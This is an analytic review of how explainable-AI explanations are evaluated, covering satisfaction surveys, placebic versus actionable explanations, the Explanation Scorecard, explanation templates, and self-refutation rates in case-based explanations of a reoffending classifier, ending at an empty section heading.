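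*Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, a study of AI systems for medical diagnosis, gives another reason for doubt. Participants who got explanations of particular diagnoses were more satisfied than a control group, but those who first read a general account of how the AI worked were not. If satisfaction is a feeling of understanding the system, the general account should have raised it. The researchers inferred that the ratings reflect the immediate situation, but the general account may have been unhelpful.

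### Feeling that one understands

Hoffman and colleagues measure users' mental models separately from satisfaction, for example by asking people to think aloud, draw a diagram or predict what the AI will do. They hypothesise that good, satisfying explanations lead to good mental models, which lead to appropriate trust and better performance. Testing that hypothesis requires a separate measure for each step. The 2023 revision adds a warning that people may say they are satisfied even when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed.

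Other researchers have measured understanding and satisfaction separately. In *GANterfactual*, a study of explanations for an AI that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, participants predicted the AI's decisions and described what they thought it paid attention to. They also rated their satisfaction on Hoffman and colleagues' scale.

Dodge and Burnett use "satisfaction" more broadly than Hoffman and colleagues, who mean a feeling that users report. Dodge and Burnett use the term for nearly anything that researchers measure with a user at work on a task, and they describe the methods for studying mental models, including the prediction task, as satisfaction methods. At one point they mention that explanations can increase satisfaction "in the colloquial sense", by which they mean the feeling that users report.

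One of their complaints about satisfaction is that researchers struggle to give partial credit for a prediction that was nearly right. That is a real problem for tests of prediction, but not for questionnaires about feelings, which have no right answers. The criticisms therefore miss the main weakness of satisfaction surveys, which is that people can be pleased and still be mistaken.

The remedy is to use a third term, user understanding, for what people can actually do with their picture of the model. Satisfaction and goodness can then keep the meanings Hoffman and colleagues gave them.

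### Explanations that add nothing

The explanation "The score reflects your record" is true but teaches people nothing. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, call such explanations placebic and contrast them with actionable explanations, which contain new information that people can use in later cases. The term "placebic" goes back to work by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues in 1978.

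They first compared the two with chess puzzles. Online workers practised on up to ten puzzles and then attempted up to five more without help. When they made a wrong move in practice, a program recommended the right one. One group got no explanation of the recommendation, another got placebic explanations such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got actionable ones such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The score for each puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds), so two moves in 30 seconds gave a score of 0.129 and two moves in 48 seconds gave 0.102.

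The researchers discarded the 44% of test attempts that were unfinished, very slow or full of mistakes, which left test results from 70 people. The actionable group scored significantly higher than the placebic group (p = 0.024) but not significantly higher than the group without explanations. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

The finding on satisfaction was weak because a small study can easily miss a real difference. The same researchers ran a larger experiment in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), with 189 people in the United States, and this time also tested whether groups were equivalent. In ten practice scenarios and ten test scenarios, participants chose the ages at which imaginary people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to get the largest total payout. A placebic explanation might read "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits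 in the long run". The actionable explanation for the same person was that someone with a long lifespan should file later, because the monthly payments would be higher.

| Test result | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess score (higher is better) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Average error in filing age, in years | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

The actionable group again did better than the placebic group (p = 0.0025). Its advantage over the group without explanations was not quite significant for errors (p = 0.073), but the actionable group earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy. The errors of the placebic group and the group without explanations were equivalent to within half a year.

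The two groups that got explanations were about equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave them. Their average ratings were equivalent to within half a point on a seven-point scale, though this result was barely significant (p = 0.048). From those ratings alone, a developer would have had no reason to prefer the explanations that worked.

Shymanski and colleagues conclude that satisfaction ratings are not enough to judge explanations. The conclusion is reasonable, but participants rated whether they enjoyed the agent, were satisfied with its explanations, and enjoyed the collaboration. None of these ratings measures a feeling of understanding, which is what Hoffman and colleagues mean by satisfaction. A separate set of questions on "explanatory power" comes closer to their meaning, because it includes whether the explanations helped people understand the scenarios better. The result on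 those questions was inconclusive because the two groups neither differed significantly nor passed the test for equivalence.

People who gave higher ratings for explanatory power also tended to make smaller errors (r = −0.32), while satisfaction with the agent was almost unrelated to errors (r = −0.07). Feeling that one understands may therefore be some indication of real understanding. But participants filled in the survey after seeing their errors and bonuses during the test, so some may have concluded from a good score that the explanations had helped.

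Neither experiment found that placebic explanations satisfied people more than no explanation did. In the second experiment, only the satisfaction ratings for the practice section were available for all three groups, and these did not differ significantly. The danger in these results is that people fail to penalize empty explanations. But in a small study of a nutrition app, cited by Shymanski and colleagues, placebic explanations also raised users' trust about as much as real ones did.

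*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that an explanation should raise trust and satisfaction only when the increase is justified. If the model that predicts reoffending is poor, a good explanation should leave the judge less happy to rely on it.

### True explanations that nobody can follow

Now suppose the court replaces the empty sentence with a printout of every calculation in a neural network with millions of parameters. The printout is sound and complete, but no judge could use it to predict the next score or notice a mistake, and few would find it satisfying.

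The checklist gives no clear result for the printout. A researcher would have to tick the items on detail and completeness, but whether the printout "helps me understand" would depend on the researcher.

Goodness alone would be a poor guide here if the developer measured only soundness and completeness, just as enjoyment was in the pension experiment. Both the printout and the placebo would fail a test of understanding, because neither would help people predict the model. But the developer could not tell from a low score what to repair. Judges might fail because the explanation was false, empty or unreadable, and the developer can distinguish these only by examining the explanation itself. Satisfaction is also worth measuring, since people may stop reading explanations they dislike.

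Tests of understanding can also give conflicting results, as they did in Baer and colleagues' heatmap study. *Measures for explainable AI* cites a study in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well but had a limited or even incorrect understanding of how it worked. In another, people who drew better diagrams of a system were not better at predicting its behavior.

### The Explanation Scorecard

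*Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023) introduces the Explanation Scorecard, which, like the checklist, is a way to judge explanations without a user present. It ranks them by how much they support people's own efforts to work out how an AI behaves. A system that offers nothing gets a null score. The other levels run from 1 to 7 and are shown here with examples from the court case.

| Level | What the user gets | Court example |
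|---|---|---|
| 1. Surface features | What the AI looked at | Prior convictions counted most |
| 2. Successes | Cases it got right | Past defendants whose outcomes it predicted correctly |
| 3. Failures | Cases it got wrong | Past defendants whose outcomes it predicted wrongly |
| 4. AI reasoning | How it decides | The full list of rules |
| 5. Diagnosis of failures | Why it got cases wrong | It wrongly flagged a man of 20 because one rule covers all men aged 18 to 20 |
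| 6. Exploration | What would change the output | With one fewer conviction, the prediction would flip |
| 7. Interactive adaptation | A way to correct the system, which then adapts | The judge criticises an explanation, and later ones improve |

A system's score on the Scorecard is the highest level that any part of its explanations reaches, even if the explanations skip lower levels. The levels only rank systems, so a score of 6 does not mean twice as good as a score of 3. Three researchers applied the Scorecard to 34 systems from papers that showed real machine-generated explanations. Two systems reached Level 7, and none scored 5.

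The first two raters agreed on only about half of the systems. Discussion raised this to 70%, and after a third rater joined and the team refined the definitions, all three agreed on everything. This shows that the raters could negotiate a consensus, but testing whether the Scorecard is reliable would require new raters to apply the finished definitions to new systems without conferring. The published scores suggest that some judgments remain difficult. Two of the systems let users mark which retrieved images belonged to a category, and the paper describes them in almost the same words, but one scored 6 and the other 7.

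Rating a system by its highest-level explanation can also hide its lower-level ones. The raters gave Level 6 to an earlier system by Dodge and colleagues that explained predictions of reoffending, because some of its explanations were counterfactuals. The system also gave explanations based on similar past cases, which the raters thought were arguably only Level 2. An explanation also doesn't have to be true to reach a high level, since a counterfactual that misdescribed the model would still count as exploration.

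The Scorecard therefore measures one aspect of goodness, the kind of help an explanation offers. Its creators leave open whether higher levels go with higher ratings of goodness or satisfaction, or with better mental models. Unlike a satisfaction survey, it can be applied to explanations that no user has seen yet, because all counterfactuals that a system builds in the same way get the same level, whichever defendant they describe.

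## What an explanation template is

An explanation template, as Dodge and Burnett use the term, is the fixed text or graphics of an explanation together with the calculation that fills in the rest. They compare a template to a factory and individual explanations to its products. For example, counterfactual explanations that a system builds in the same way share a template.

One of their templates produced the explanation about the 151 matching people in the training set. For another defendant, it reported 8 matching people, of whom 2 reoffended (25%). With its gaps marked, the template looks like this:

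> Prediction: [class]. The training set contained [n] individuals matching this one. [m] of them reoffended ([100 × m/n]%).

The words outside the brackets stay the same for every defendant. A program fills in the brackets by running the classifier, finding the matching training records and counting how many of the people in those records reoffended.

Dodge and Burnett define templates in words, but the definition is easy to express as a function:

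e = T(f, D, x) = s(c(f, D, x))

Here f is the model, D is its training data, x is the input and e is the explanation. The calculation c returns the values for the gaps, and s puts them into the fixed text or picture. For the defendant with 8 matches, c returns "likely to reoffend", 8 and 2, and s turns these into sentences. T is the template, and T(f, D, x) is a single explanation.

A change to either s or c creates a new template. Dodge and Burnett illustrate this with a deliberately bad alternative. For a defendant with 80 matches, of whom 20 reoffended, their original template reports both numbers. The alternative reports only that 20 matching people "also reoffended" and leaves out the 60 who did not. A paper could call either a "case-based explanation", so the name of a style doesn't identify a template. The designer also has to decide whether to show the single most similar person,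 a fixed number of similar people, or everyone within a certain distance.

### From fixed sentences to generated explanations

Templates are much older than the proposal to measure them. The earliest example Dodge and Burnett could find is *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009), which used templates to explain a planning system that advised students on which courses to take. The system estimated how often each choice would lead to various later situations, gave each situation a reward, and recommended the choice with the highest expected total reward.

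Khan and colleagues wrote three fixed sentences about how often the recommended choice would lead to a situation. The program used the strongest sentence if this frequency was at least twice that of the next best choice, a weaker one if no other choice did better, and otherwise one that gave only the frequency. (Similar rules covered situations to avoid.) One student read that a pair of courses was "likely to take you to CoursesCompleted = 6, TermNumber = Final about 0.86 times", and that no other choice did better.

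The program also worked out how many sentences to show. It multiplied each situation's frequency by its reward, then added sentences, starting with the most important, until they were enough to prove that the recommendation was better than every alternative. Suppose completing six courses is worth 10 points, covering three subject areas is worth 5, and failing at either is worth nothing. If the recommended courses lead to the two successes 0.86 and 0.90 times respectively, the successes contribute 8.6 and 4.5 points. One sentence is enough if the next best choice is worth 8 points in total, but the student needs both if it is worth 10.

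The program in this example could be counted as having three templates or one. Each sentence fits the definition, but a student sees only what the sentences and the rules for choosing them produce together. It makes more sense to judge the sentences and rules as one template, because a faulty rule could put a good sentence in the wrong place.

Khan and colleagues showed each of 37 students three generated explanations and two from human advisers. In 59% of responses, students said they understood the generated explanation without further information. About two thirds found the advisers' explanations easier to understand. The fixed wording may be part of the reason, since "about 0.86 times" is an odd way to describe the chance of finishing six courses.

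The idea predates 2009. The same researchers proposed slightly different templates in *Explaining Recommendations Generated by MDPs* (2008), and they cite two other groups that used templates in 2007.

Dodge and Burnett drew more directly on *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018). That paper studied whether explanations affect how fair automated decisions seem. The researchers invented people whom a computer had refused a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, and wrote explanations in four styles. In one case-based explanation, a driver called Sarah learned about Claire, a similar customer who had an accident the following year. Claire was also invented, and there was no real model behind the decisions. Binns and colleagues said they were not concerned with how faithfully the explanations conveyed a model's logic. In terms of the formula,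 they designed s but had no c.

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, trained a real classifier on the COMPAS data and wrote programs that generated all four styles of explanation for any defendant. This let them compare the styles on the same cases without differences in how a person had written each explanation.

### Four templates for one defendant

One defendant, whom the researchers call Iliana, is an African-American woman aged 18 to 29. She faces a misdemeanour charge and has juvenile convictions but no other prior convictions. The classifier predicts that she will reoffend. It uses race as a feature because Dodge and colleagues wanted to see whether explanations would help people notice unfairness.

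| Template | Part of Iliana's explanation | How the program fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic | "58% in 18-29 age group re-offended" | For each category, finds the share of people in the training set whose outcome matches the prediction |
| Input influence | "18-29 (++++)" and "30-39 (+)" | Sorts the model's weights into 11 steps and shows them as plus or minus signs |
| Sensitivity | "If it had been Caucasian, she would have been predicted as NOT likely…" | Changes one feature at a time and reports changes that flip the prediction |
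| Case-based | "The training set contained 10 individuals identical to Iliana", of whom 6 reoffended (60%) | Finds people with the same features and counts those whose outcome matches the prediction |

If nobody in the training set has the same features, the case-based template shows the most similar person and that person's outcome instead. The template therefore has two fixed forms and a rule for choosing between them, as Khan and colleagues' sentences do.

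*The Case Against Case-Based Explanation* (Dodge, 2022) lists three things an explanation can use: the decision boundary, the case in question and the training data, which correspond to f, x and D in the formula. Input influence describes the boundary, and sensitivity relates Iliana to it. The case-based template relates her to the training data and makes almost no use of the boundary. The demographic template uses the training data as indirect evidence of where the boundary lies. It would report the same 58% for young defendants even if the model ignored age, provided the prediction stayed the same.

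The templates also differ in how much their explanations vary between defendants. The input-influence template gives every defendant the same list of weights, with asterisks beside the categories that apply. The demographic template has two lists, one for each prediction, also with asterisks. A reader of Iliana's input-influence explanation has seen nearly everything that template can produce for this model, but can learn little from her case-based explanation about what the next defendant will get.

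In this example, a researcher could read every possible explanation. The model uses two racial groups, five age bands, two types of charge, five bands for prior convictions, and whether the person has juvenile convictions. That makes 2 × 5 × 2 × 5 × 2 = 200 possible combinations, so each template can produce at most 200 different explanations. Nobody could list every explanation for a model that takes photographs or free text as input.

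### Algorithms, reference explanations and rubrics

An explanation algorithm is usually only part of a template. LIME, for example, calculates attributions but does not determine whether a judge sees them as a bar chart, a sentence or a row of plus signs. That choice can remove information. On an 11-step scale, two categories with different weights can get the same number of plus signs. A removal test applied to the original weights would miss this loss, because it would score only the calculation (c) and ignore the display (s).

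Dodge and Burnett propose to measure the template itself, and no step of their proposal compares an explanation with a model answer. If a lawyer wrote an ideal explanation of Iliana's prediction for comparison, that would be a reference explanation. A template is not a standard that good explanations should match, though the word might suggest one. It can be a bad template, like the alternative that leaves out 60 people.

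A scoring rubric is a set of criteria for judging explanations. Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrik's Cube*, offer one for explanations written by people or language models. The evaluator first checks whether the explanation contains an action, such as a choice of answer, and a reason for it. If it has both, the evaluator gives yes-or-no answers on six qualities:

- grammar
- word choice
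- cohesion
- conciseness
- appropriateness
- coherence

A single "no" answer makes the explanation bad. An explanation that passes can move up a level if it also offers plausible evidence, and then another level if it tries to persuade and its stance is clear.

Galvan-Sosa and colleagues collected about 26,000 explanations of answers to reasoning and language tasks, and evaluated about 5,000 of them. Bad explanations by language models were mostly bad because they were not concise. The rubric leaves out fidelity, which its designers considered too specific to the workings of AI models for a general-purpose tool. The false rationale about the seriousness of the charge could therefore pass the rubric.

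A researcher could use a rubric to measure how good a template is. They would generate an explanation from the template for every defendant in the test set, apply the rubric to each, and report the share that were good.

### Heatmaps

Dodge and Burnett give sentences as examples, but note that the idea extends to visual explanations. In a heatmap, the attributions fill the gaps, while the layout, legend and the rule for turning numbers into colours are fixed.

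The colour scale has to be part of the template because it can change what a reader concludes. Suppose a program explains two X-ray predictions, and the largest attribution is 0.90 in the first image and 0.01 in the second. If the program rescales the colours for each image, both heatmaps have a bright red patch. If it uses a fixed scale from 0 to 1, the second heatmap looks almost blank. The attributions are the same either way, but only the fixed scale shows a doctor that no single area of the second image mattered much.

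### Explanations written by language models

Language models can turn feature scores into prose, but the wording changes every time, which makes it harder to say what the template is. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) developed automatic measures for such prose and used them to identify problems with hallucination, where a language model makes things up.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *From XAI to Stories*, published the prompts they used to get language models to explain forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. Every prompt asked for an explanation that a non-technical reader could follow, with no more than six bullet points and 200 words. Each prompt also had square-bracketed gaps for the forecast, the forecasting model's usual error, recent consumption and, in most cases, feature scores.

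The prompt is certainly a template, but what it produces is the language model's input, which the household never sees. The researchers also set the language models to choose words with some randomness, so the same prompt could lead to different explanations. The formula needs another term for this:

e = T(f, D, x, z)

Here z stands for the random choices, and T now includes the prompt, the language model and its settings, and the calculation of the feature scores. The explanation template is therefore this whole process, not just the prompt. This stretches Dodge and Burnett's definition, since the process has no fixed sentences, but it fits their comparison with a factory.

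Because of the random term, a developer has to generate several explanations for the same input to find out how much they vary. Errors are also harder to find, because a language model may add a false statement to a single explanation, whereas one in fixed text appears every time. In an example from Lukassen and colleagues, the language model added that autumn weather may reduce the need for heating or cooling, although its input contained nothing about the weather. The same text attributes the forecast mainly to last week's consumption, but the feature scores in the input add up to only 5 kWh, while the forecast is 23 kWh above the baseline. The explanation does not mention this gap, which may come from the scores of four earlier weeks that the example omits.

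The researchers varied four things to see what affected quality. They used four forecasting models, three language models, and eight ways of prompting, from plain instructions to merging seven drafts into one. They also took feature scores from LIME or SHAP, or left them out. SHAP divides the difference between a forecast and a baseline among the features. After excluding combinations that made no sense, they had 660 explanations of forecasts for three different weeks. Two language models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance to lay people, relevance to experts, and helpfulness.

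| What varied | Highest average score | Lowest average score |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | DeepSeek-R1, 4.66 | Llama-3-8B, 3.90 |
| Prompting | Seven drafts merged, 4.44 | Six-step outline, 4.01 |
| Forecasting model (no SHAP or LIME scores) | XGBoost, 4.39 | SARIMAX, 4.10 |
| Feature scores | SHAP and LIME, 4.28 | None, 4.24 |

The choice of language model accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in ratings, depending on the criterion. Feature scores significantly affected only relevance for experts, where they accounted for 2% of the variation. Plain instructions received an average rating of 4.35, almost as high as merging seven drafts, at about a seventh of the cost.

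The judges rated accuracy only against the information in the prompt and were instructed not to penalise anything the prompt had left out. Without feature scores, a language model had little basis for explaining why a forecast was high, but it could still get full marks for accuracy by repeating the numbers it had. The ratings therefore don't show that feature scores are nearly useless. They show how well the explanations presented their input and how useful they seemed to the language models that judged them. No people took part. DeepSeek-R1 also rated its own explanations, and averaging its ratings with GPT-4's reduces any bias towards its own explanations but does not remove it.

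Lukassen and colleagues conclude that asking for step-by-step reasoning makes explanations worse, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. They did not use step-by-step prompts with DeepSeek-R1, which had the highest scores, so the averages for those prompts come only from the two weaker language models. The simplest step-by-step prompt scored 4.17, slightly above those two models' average of about 4.10 across all prompts.

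They also describe an "interpretability paradox". SARIMAX, a classical statistical model, got the lowest score in its comparison even though statisticians can read it directly and it forecast better than two of the other three models. They suggest feature scores may be easier for language models to put into words than statistical coefficients, but this cannot be the whole reason, because the comparison used only explanations written without feature scores. The SARIMAX prompts also included a long statistical printout, which may have made the explanations harder for lay readers to follow.

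If the forecasting model counts as an input, the study covered 66 templates, each combining a language model, a way of prompting and a source of feature scores. Each template produced only 9 or 12 explanations, one per input. The results can therefore be used to compare language models on average, but not to measure how much one template's explanations vary when the input stays the same.

The language models are now old, and the ranking may not hold for newer ones. But changing the language model moved the average score by 0.76, while changing the prompt moved it by at most 0.43, so a developer who published only the prompt would leave out the part of the template that affected the scores most.

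## How a template is measured over a whole test set

A program can run a template on every record in a test set, which lets a developer look for faults across all the explanations. Dodge and Burnett first did this to compare two classifiers, one trained on the original court data and one on data adjusted to reduce racial bias. They drew a histogram of the percentages in their case-based explanations. The histogram also showed that some explanations contradicted the predictions they were meant to explain.

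The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the model, the training data and the template.
2. Run the template on every input in the test set.
3. Extract the same quantity from each explanation.
4. Plot the distribution of that quantity and count the explanations in any range that indicates a problem.

For the case-based template, the quantity is the share of matching people whose recorded outcome agrees with the prediction:

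m(x) = (matching training examples with label f(x)) / (all matching training examples)

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for defendant x. The model predicted "likely to reoffend" for both of Dodge and Burnett's sample defendants. For one, 93 of 151 matching people reoffended, so m(x) is 62%. For the other, 2 of 8 did, so m(x) is 25%. If the model had predicted that the second defendant would not reoffend, m(x) would be 75%, because 6 of the 8 did not.

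An explanation is convincing when m(x) is near 100%. When m(x) is near 50%, the explanation is unsupported, because the matching people are split about evenly between the two classes. When m(x) is near 0%, the explanation is self-refuting, because the model predicted that someone would reoffend although almost nobody who matches them did.

The self-refutation rate is the share of test inputs for which m(x) is below a chosen threshold. Dodge and colleagues trained their classifier on 4,222 records and tested it on 1,056. With a threshold of 50%, 16% of the test cases, or about 170 defendants, were self-refuting. m(x) was between 45% and 55% for 24% of the test cases. These ranges overlap, so between 24% and 40% of the explanations must have had at least one of the two problems.

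How many explanations count as self-refuting depends on the threshold. The explanation with 2 matches out of 8 is self-refuting at a threshold of 50% but not at 10%. Dodge and Burnett reserve the term for values near 0%, a much stricter standard than under 50%, and call such explanations rare. *The Case Against Case-Based Explanation* repeats the 16% figure but illustrates a contradiction with a value of 10%. The 16% therefore does not estimate how many explanations fall near zero.

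An average wouldn't need a threshold, but it would hide the worst cases. Suppose m(x) is 90% for 90 defendants and 0% for another ten. The average is 81%, the same as if m(x) were 81% for everyone. For the same reason, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, measure faithfulness by counting the explanations whose error reaches a threshold instead of averaging the errors.

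### Small groups

The percentage also conceals how many people it is based on. If only eight people match a defendant, two or three different outcomes could turn a self-refuting explanation into an unsupported or even a convincing one. Dodge and Burnett do not adjust for this, but a developer could extend their method with a confidence interval. The Wilson interval suits small groups:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

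Here p is m(x), n is the number of matching people, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The calculation treats the matching people as a random sample of everyone with the same features. The table shows the results for the two sample defendants and a third from Dodge and Burnett's paper. The model predicts that all three will reoffend.

| Matching people | Reoffended | m(x) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
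| 8 | 2 | 25% | 7% to 59% |
| 80 | 20 | 25% | 17% to 35% |
| 151 | 93 | 62% | 54% to 69% |

The defendants with 8 and 80 matches have the same m(x), but only the larger group is good evidence against the prediction. With eight matches, the true reoffending rate for people like this defendant could be above 50%, so "likely to reoffend" could be the better prediction and the explanation could only seem self-refuting.

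A stricter threshold doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, because small groups produce extreme percentages more easily. If none of three matching people reoffended, m(x) is 0%, but the interval still reaches 56%. When the template falls back on the single most similar person, m(x) can only be 0% or 100%. A developer who looked only at values near zero would therefore find many of the explanations with the least evidence.

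The developer would do better to call an explanation self-refuting only if its whole interval is below 50%. The rate for the court data would then be 16% or lower, depending on the sizes of the groups. Some errors would remain, because the developer would calculate intervals for up to 200 combinations of features, and a few intervals would miss the true rate by chance.

### A template that never refutes itself

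A template can easily get a perfect score, as Dodge and Burnett's deliberately bad alternative shows. It mentions only 20 of a defendant's 80 matches. All 20 agree with the prediction, so m(x), if read from the text, is 100%. The same is true for every defendant with at least one agreeing match, and the self-refutation rate is zero.

The developer could calculate m(x) from the training data instead of the text. Both templates would then get 25% for this defendant, because they use the same model and the same records. The alternative would no longer look better than the original, only equally good.

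Measuring coverage, the share of matching people that an explanation reports, can reveal the omission. Coverage is 100% for the original template and 25% for the alternative. Dodge and Burnett think most people would judge the alternative to be worse overall, but they write that "we cannot measure how much". The alternative never contradicts itself but tells less of the truth, and there is no agreed way to weigh consistency against completeness. Coverage does not settle this because it does not measure whether an omission matters. If all 80 people had reoffended, an explanation that mentioned only 20 would also have 25% coverage, but including the other 60 would not have changed anyone's mind.

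Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg acknowledge a similar weakness in their own measure, which checks whether a simple rule gives the same outputs as the model within some region around a case. An explanation whose region contains only that case gets a perfect score, although it adds nothing to the prediction.

Displays that show only agreeing cases are used in practice and are not always bad. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, asked 98 people to judge whether a model had correctly labelled handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script the participants had not learned. Each of the 36 images came with three training examples of the digit the model had predicted. One group saw the examples closest to the image, and the other saw examples typical of the predicted digit.

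Half of the model's labels were wrong. People who saw typical examples rated the correctness of the wrong labels 2.49 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.83 in the other group, while ratings for correct labels were almost the same. So they noticed errors more readily, even though none of the examples contradicted the model's label. They could see that the image looked different from the examples. A judge who reads that 20 matching people reoffended can't make a comparison like that. The study had no group that saw examples of other digits, which might have helped more.

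### What m(x) measures

Because matching people in the court data have identical features, a deterministic model makes the same prediction for all of them. For the defendant with eight matches, the classifier also predicts that all eight will reoffend, and it is wrong about six. m(x) is therefore the classifier's accuracy on the training records with this combination of features.

The average m(x) over the test set should therefore be close to the classifier's overall accuracy, which was about 67%, and m(x) falls below 50% exactly when the classifier's prediction differs from the outcome of most matching records. A table that gave the majority outcome for each of the 200 combinations would never do this, so its self-refutation rate would be zero wherever there were exact matches.

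That table would not necessarily be a better model. When only eight people match, their majority may be due to chance. Dodge and colleagues used logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature and learns those weights from everyone in the training set. It can predict the opposite of what happened in six of eight matching records because many similar people did reoffend. A developer who tried to eliminate self-refutation by making the model follow every small group could make its predictions worse.

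*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) proposes two measures that compare the explanation with the model, which none of the above does. Consistency is the chance that two cases with the same explanation get the same prediction. Sufficiency is the chance that another case the explanation applies to gets the same prediction. For example, if a classifier labels a picture as savannah because it "contains a zebra", it should also label other pictures with zebras as savannah.

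If we take the case-based explanation to apply to everyone with the defendant's features, they all get the same prediction. Sufficiency is therefore 100% for every defendant, even those with self-refuting explanations. Because sufficiency is calculated from the model's outputs and m(x) from the recorded outcomes, the same explanation can have a sufficiency of 100% and an m(x) of 0%.

If the template counts people who are similar rather than identical, m(x) can be low even when the model makes no mistakes, because the decision boundary may run between those people. Suppose ten people are similar to a defendant who the model predicts will reoffend. The model predicts that five of them will reoffend and five will not, and all ten predictions are correct. Then m(x) is only 50%.

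A developer can check whether this has happened by counting how many of the similar people get the same prediction as the defendant. *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026) defines a measure of this kind, called neighbor similarity, and interprets it as uncertainty about the classification. If nearly all the neighbors get the same prediction and m(x) is still low, the model's predictions don't match the records.

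### A fault in the template or a warning about the model

Self-refutation is a fault in the template if another, equally reasonable way of choosing cases would remove it. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, tested 14 methods of finding the training example most relevant to a prediction. Their "identical class test" checks whether that example belongs to the class the model predicted. This is m(x) with a single match, so the share of failures is a self-refutation rate.

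The experiments used images, text and tables, and each of the ten runs sampled 500 test cases. The methods' average pass rates ranged from 22.6% to 99.6%, so their self-refutation rates ranged from 77.4% down to 0.4%. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) reuses the test and gives a baseline for comparison. If there are C equally common classes, a method that picks training examples at random should pass in 1/C of cases, or 50% when there are two classes.

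Every method was tested on the same models and data, so much of the difference must come from the template. Hanawa and colleagues found that several of the worst methods kept selecting the same few extreme training examples, whatever the class of the image they were explaining, which is a fault in the methods rather than the model.

However, the winning method had an advantage, because a preference for agreement is partly built into it. It compares the changes that two examples would cause in the model during training, and those changes depend on the examples' labels. Hanawa and colleagues show that, for a simple linear model, the formula tends to give higher scores to examples of the predicted class. Dodge and Burnett's alternative template also has this preference built in, but much more crudely.

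Hanawa and colleagues count the identical class test as a measure of plausibility. They think people who read "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog" will stop trusting the model, even if its predictions are good. They measure faithfulness with a version of the scrambling test, which checks whether the ranking of training examples changes with the model. Exact matching in the court data would fail this test, because a defendant is matched to the same people whichever model made the prediction.

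But exact matching also prevents the template from using badly chosen cases. If six of eight matching people did not reoffend, the template shows the records correctly, and the model's prediction conflicts with them. Self-refutation is then a warning that the model may be wrong about this defendant, or that the group is too small to judge.

*To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) gives evidence that such warnings can be useful. Its trust score divides a case's distance from the nearest other class by its distance from the predicted class. If a case is 1 unit from the "will not reoffend" examples and 4 units from the "will reoffend" examples, a prediction of reoffending gets a score of 0.25. Low scores identified wrong predictions better than the classifier's own confidence did, at least when the data did not have too many features.

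The score can't be applied directly to the court data because people with identical features often have different outcomes, which would make both distances zero. Jiang and colleagues also point out that a low score indicates an unreasonable prediction, not necessarily a wrong one. If half the people with certain features reoffend, even the best possible classifier will often be wrong about them.

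This also limits one of Dodge and Burnett's recommendations. They advise designers to look for more evidence when an explanation is unsupported, and to find out why the contradiction exists when an explanation refutes itself. More evidence should help if 4 of 8 matching people reoffended, but if 500 of 1,000 did, more records will probably confirm that reoffending is about as likely as not. The useful response in that case is to tell the judge so.

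### True counts and a false suggestion

The sentence "2 of them reoffended (25%)" and the one about 93 of 151 are both true, but neither describes how the classifier reached its prediction. The classifier uses logistic regression, which calculates a weighted sum and doesn't look for matching people. A reader who gets these numbers as the explanation will naturally assume that it looked up similar people and counted their outcomes.

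Dodge and Burnett therefore call the problem a lack of soundness. In *The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, Dodge says more strongly that if an explanation assumes a structure the classifier does not have, "you are lying to people".

*Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) argues that similar cases can help justify a prediction even if the model never looked them up, because most machine learning methods tend to put similar cases in the same class. This is reasonable when the explanation describes what the model would predict for similar people. It gives less support to an explanation that counts what happened to them, because a model can make the same prediction for eight people and be wrong about six.

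The self-refutation rate is a poor measure of how often the template falsely suggests that the classifier counted cases. Every explanation from the template suggests this, not only the 16% that refute themselves. The 93 of 151 and 2 of 8 explanations both do so equally, and the first may mislead people more because nothing in it looks odd.

The developer could fix the wording without changing any numbers, for example by beginning the template with "The model did not use this comparison. Among past defendants with the same features…" This would remove most of the false suggestion, but it would not change m(x) for any defendant. A complete assessment of a template therefore requires someone to read its fixed text, which takes only a few minutes because the text is the same in every explanation.

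### The same procedure for sensitivity explanations

For the sensitivity template, a natural quantity to measure is k(x), the number of single-feature changes that would flip the prediction. When k(x) = 0, the template gives no explanation, so the share of test cases with k(x) = 0 is its failure rate.

Self-refutation is not a concern here because the program runs the model again for each change. If it reports that one fewer conviction would flip the prediction, that is true unless the program has a bug. A large k(x) isn't necessarily good. For a defendant near the decision boundary, many changes may flip the prediction, and a long list of them could be hard to use.

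The developer can also count how many predictions each kind of change would flip. Dodge and colleagues found 23 cases, about 2% of the test set, in which changing only the defendant's race would flip the prediction of the classifier trained on the original data. This count reveals unfairness in the model, and exposing it is a merit of the template.

### Audits of real explanations

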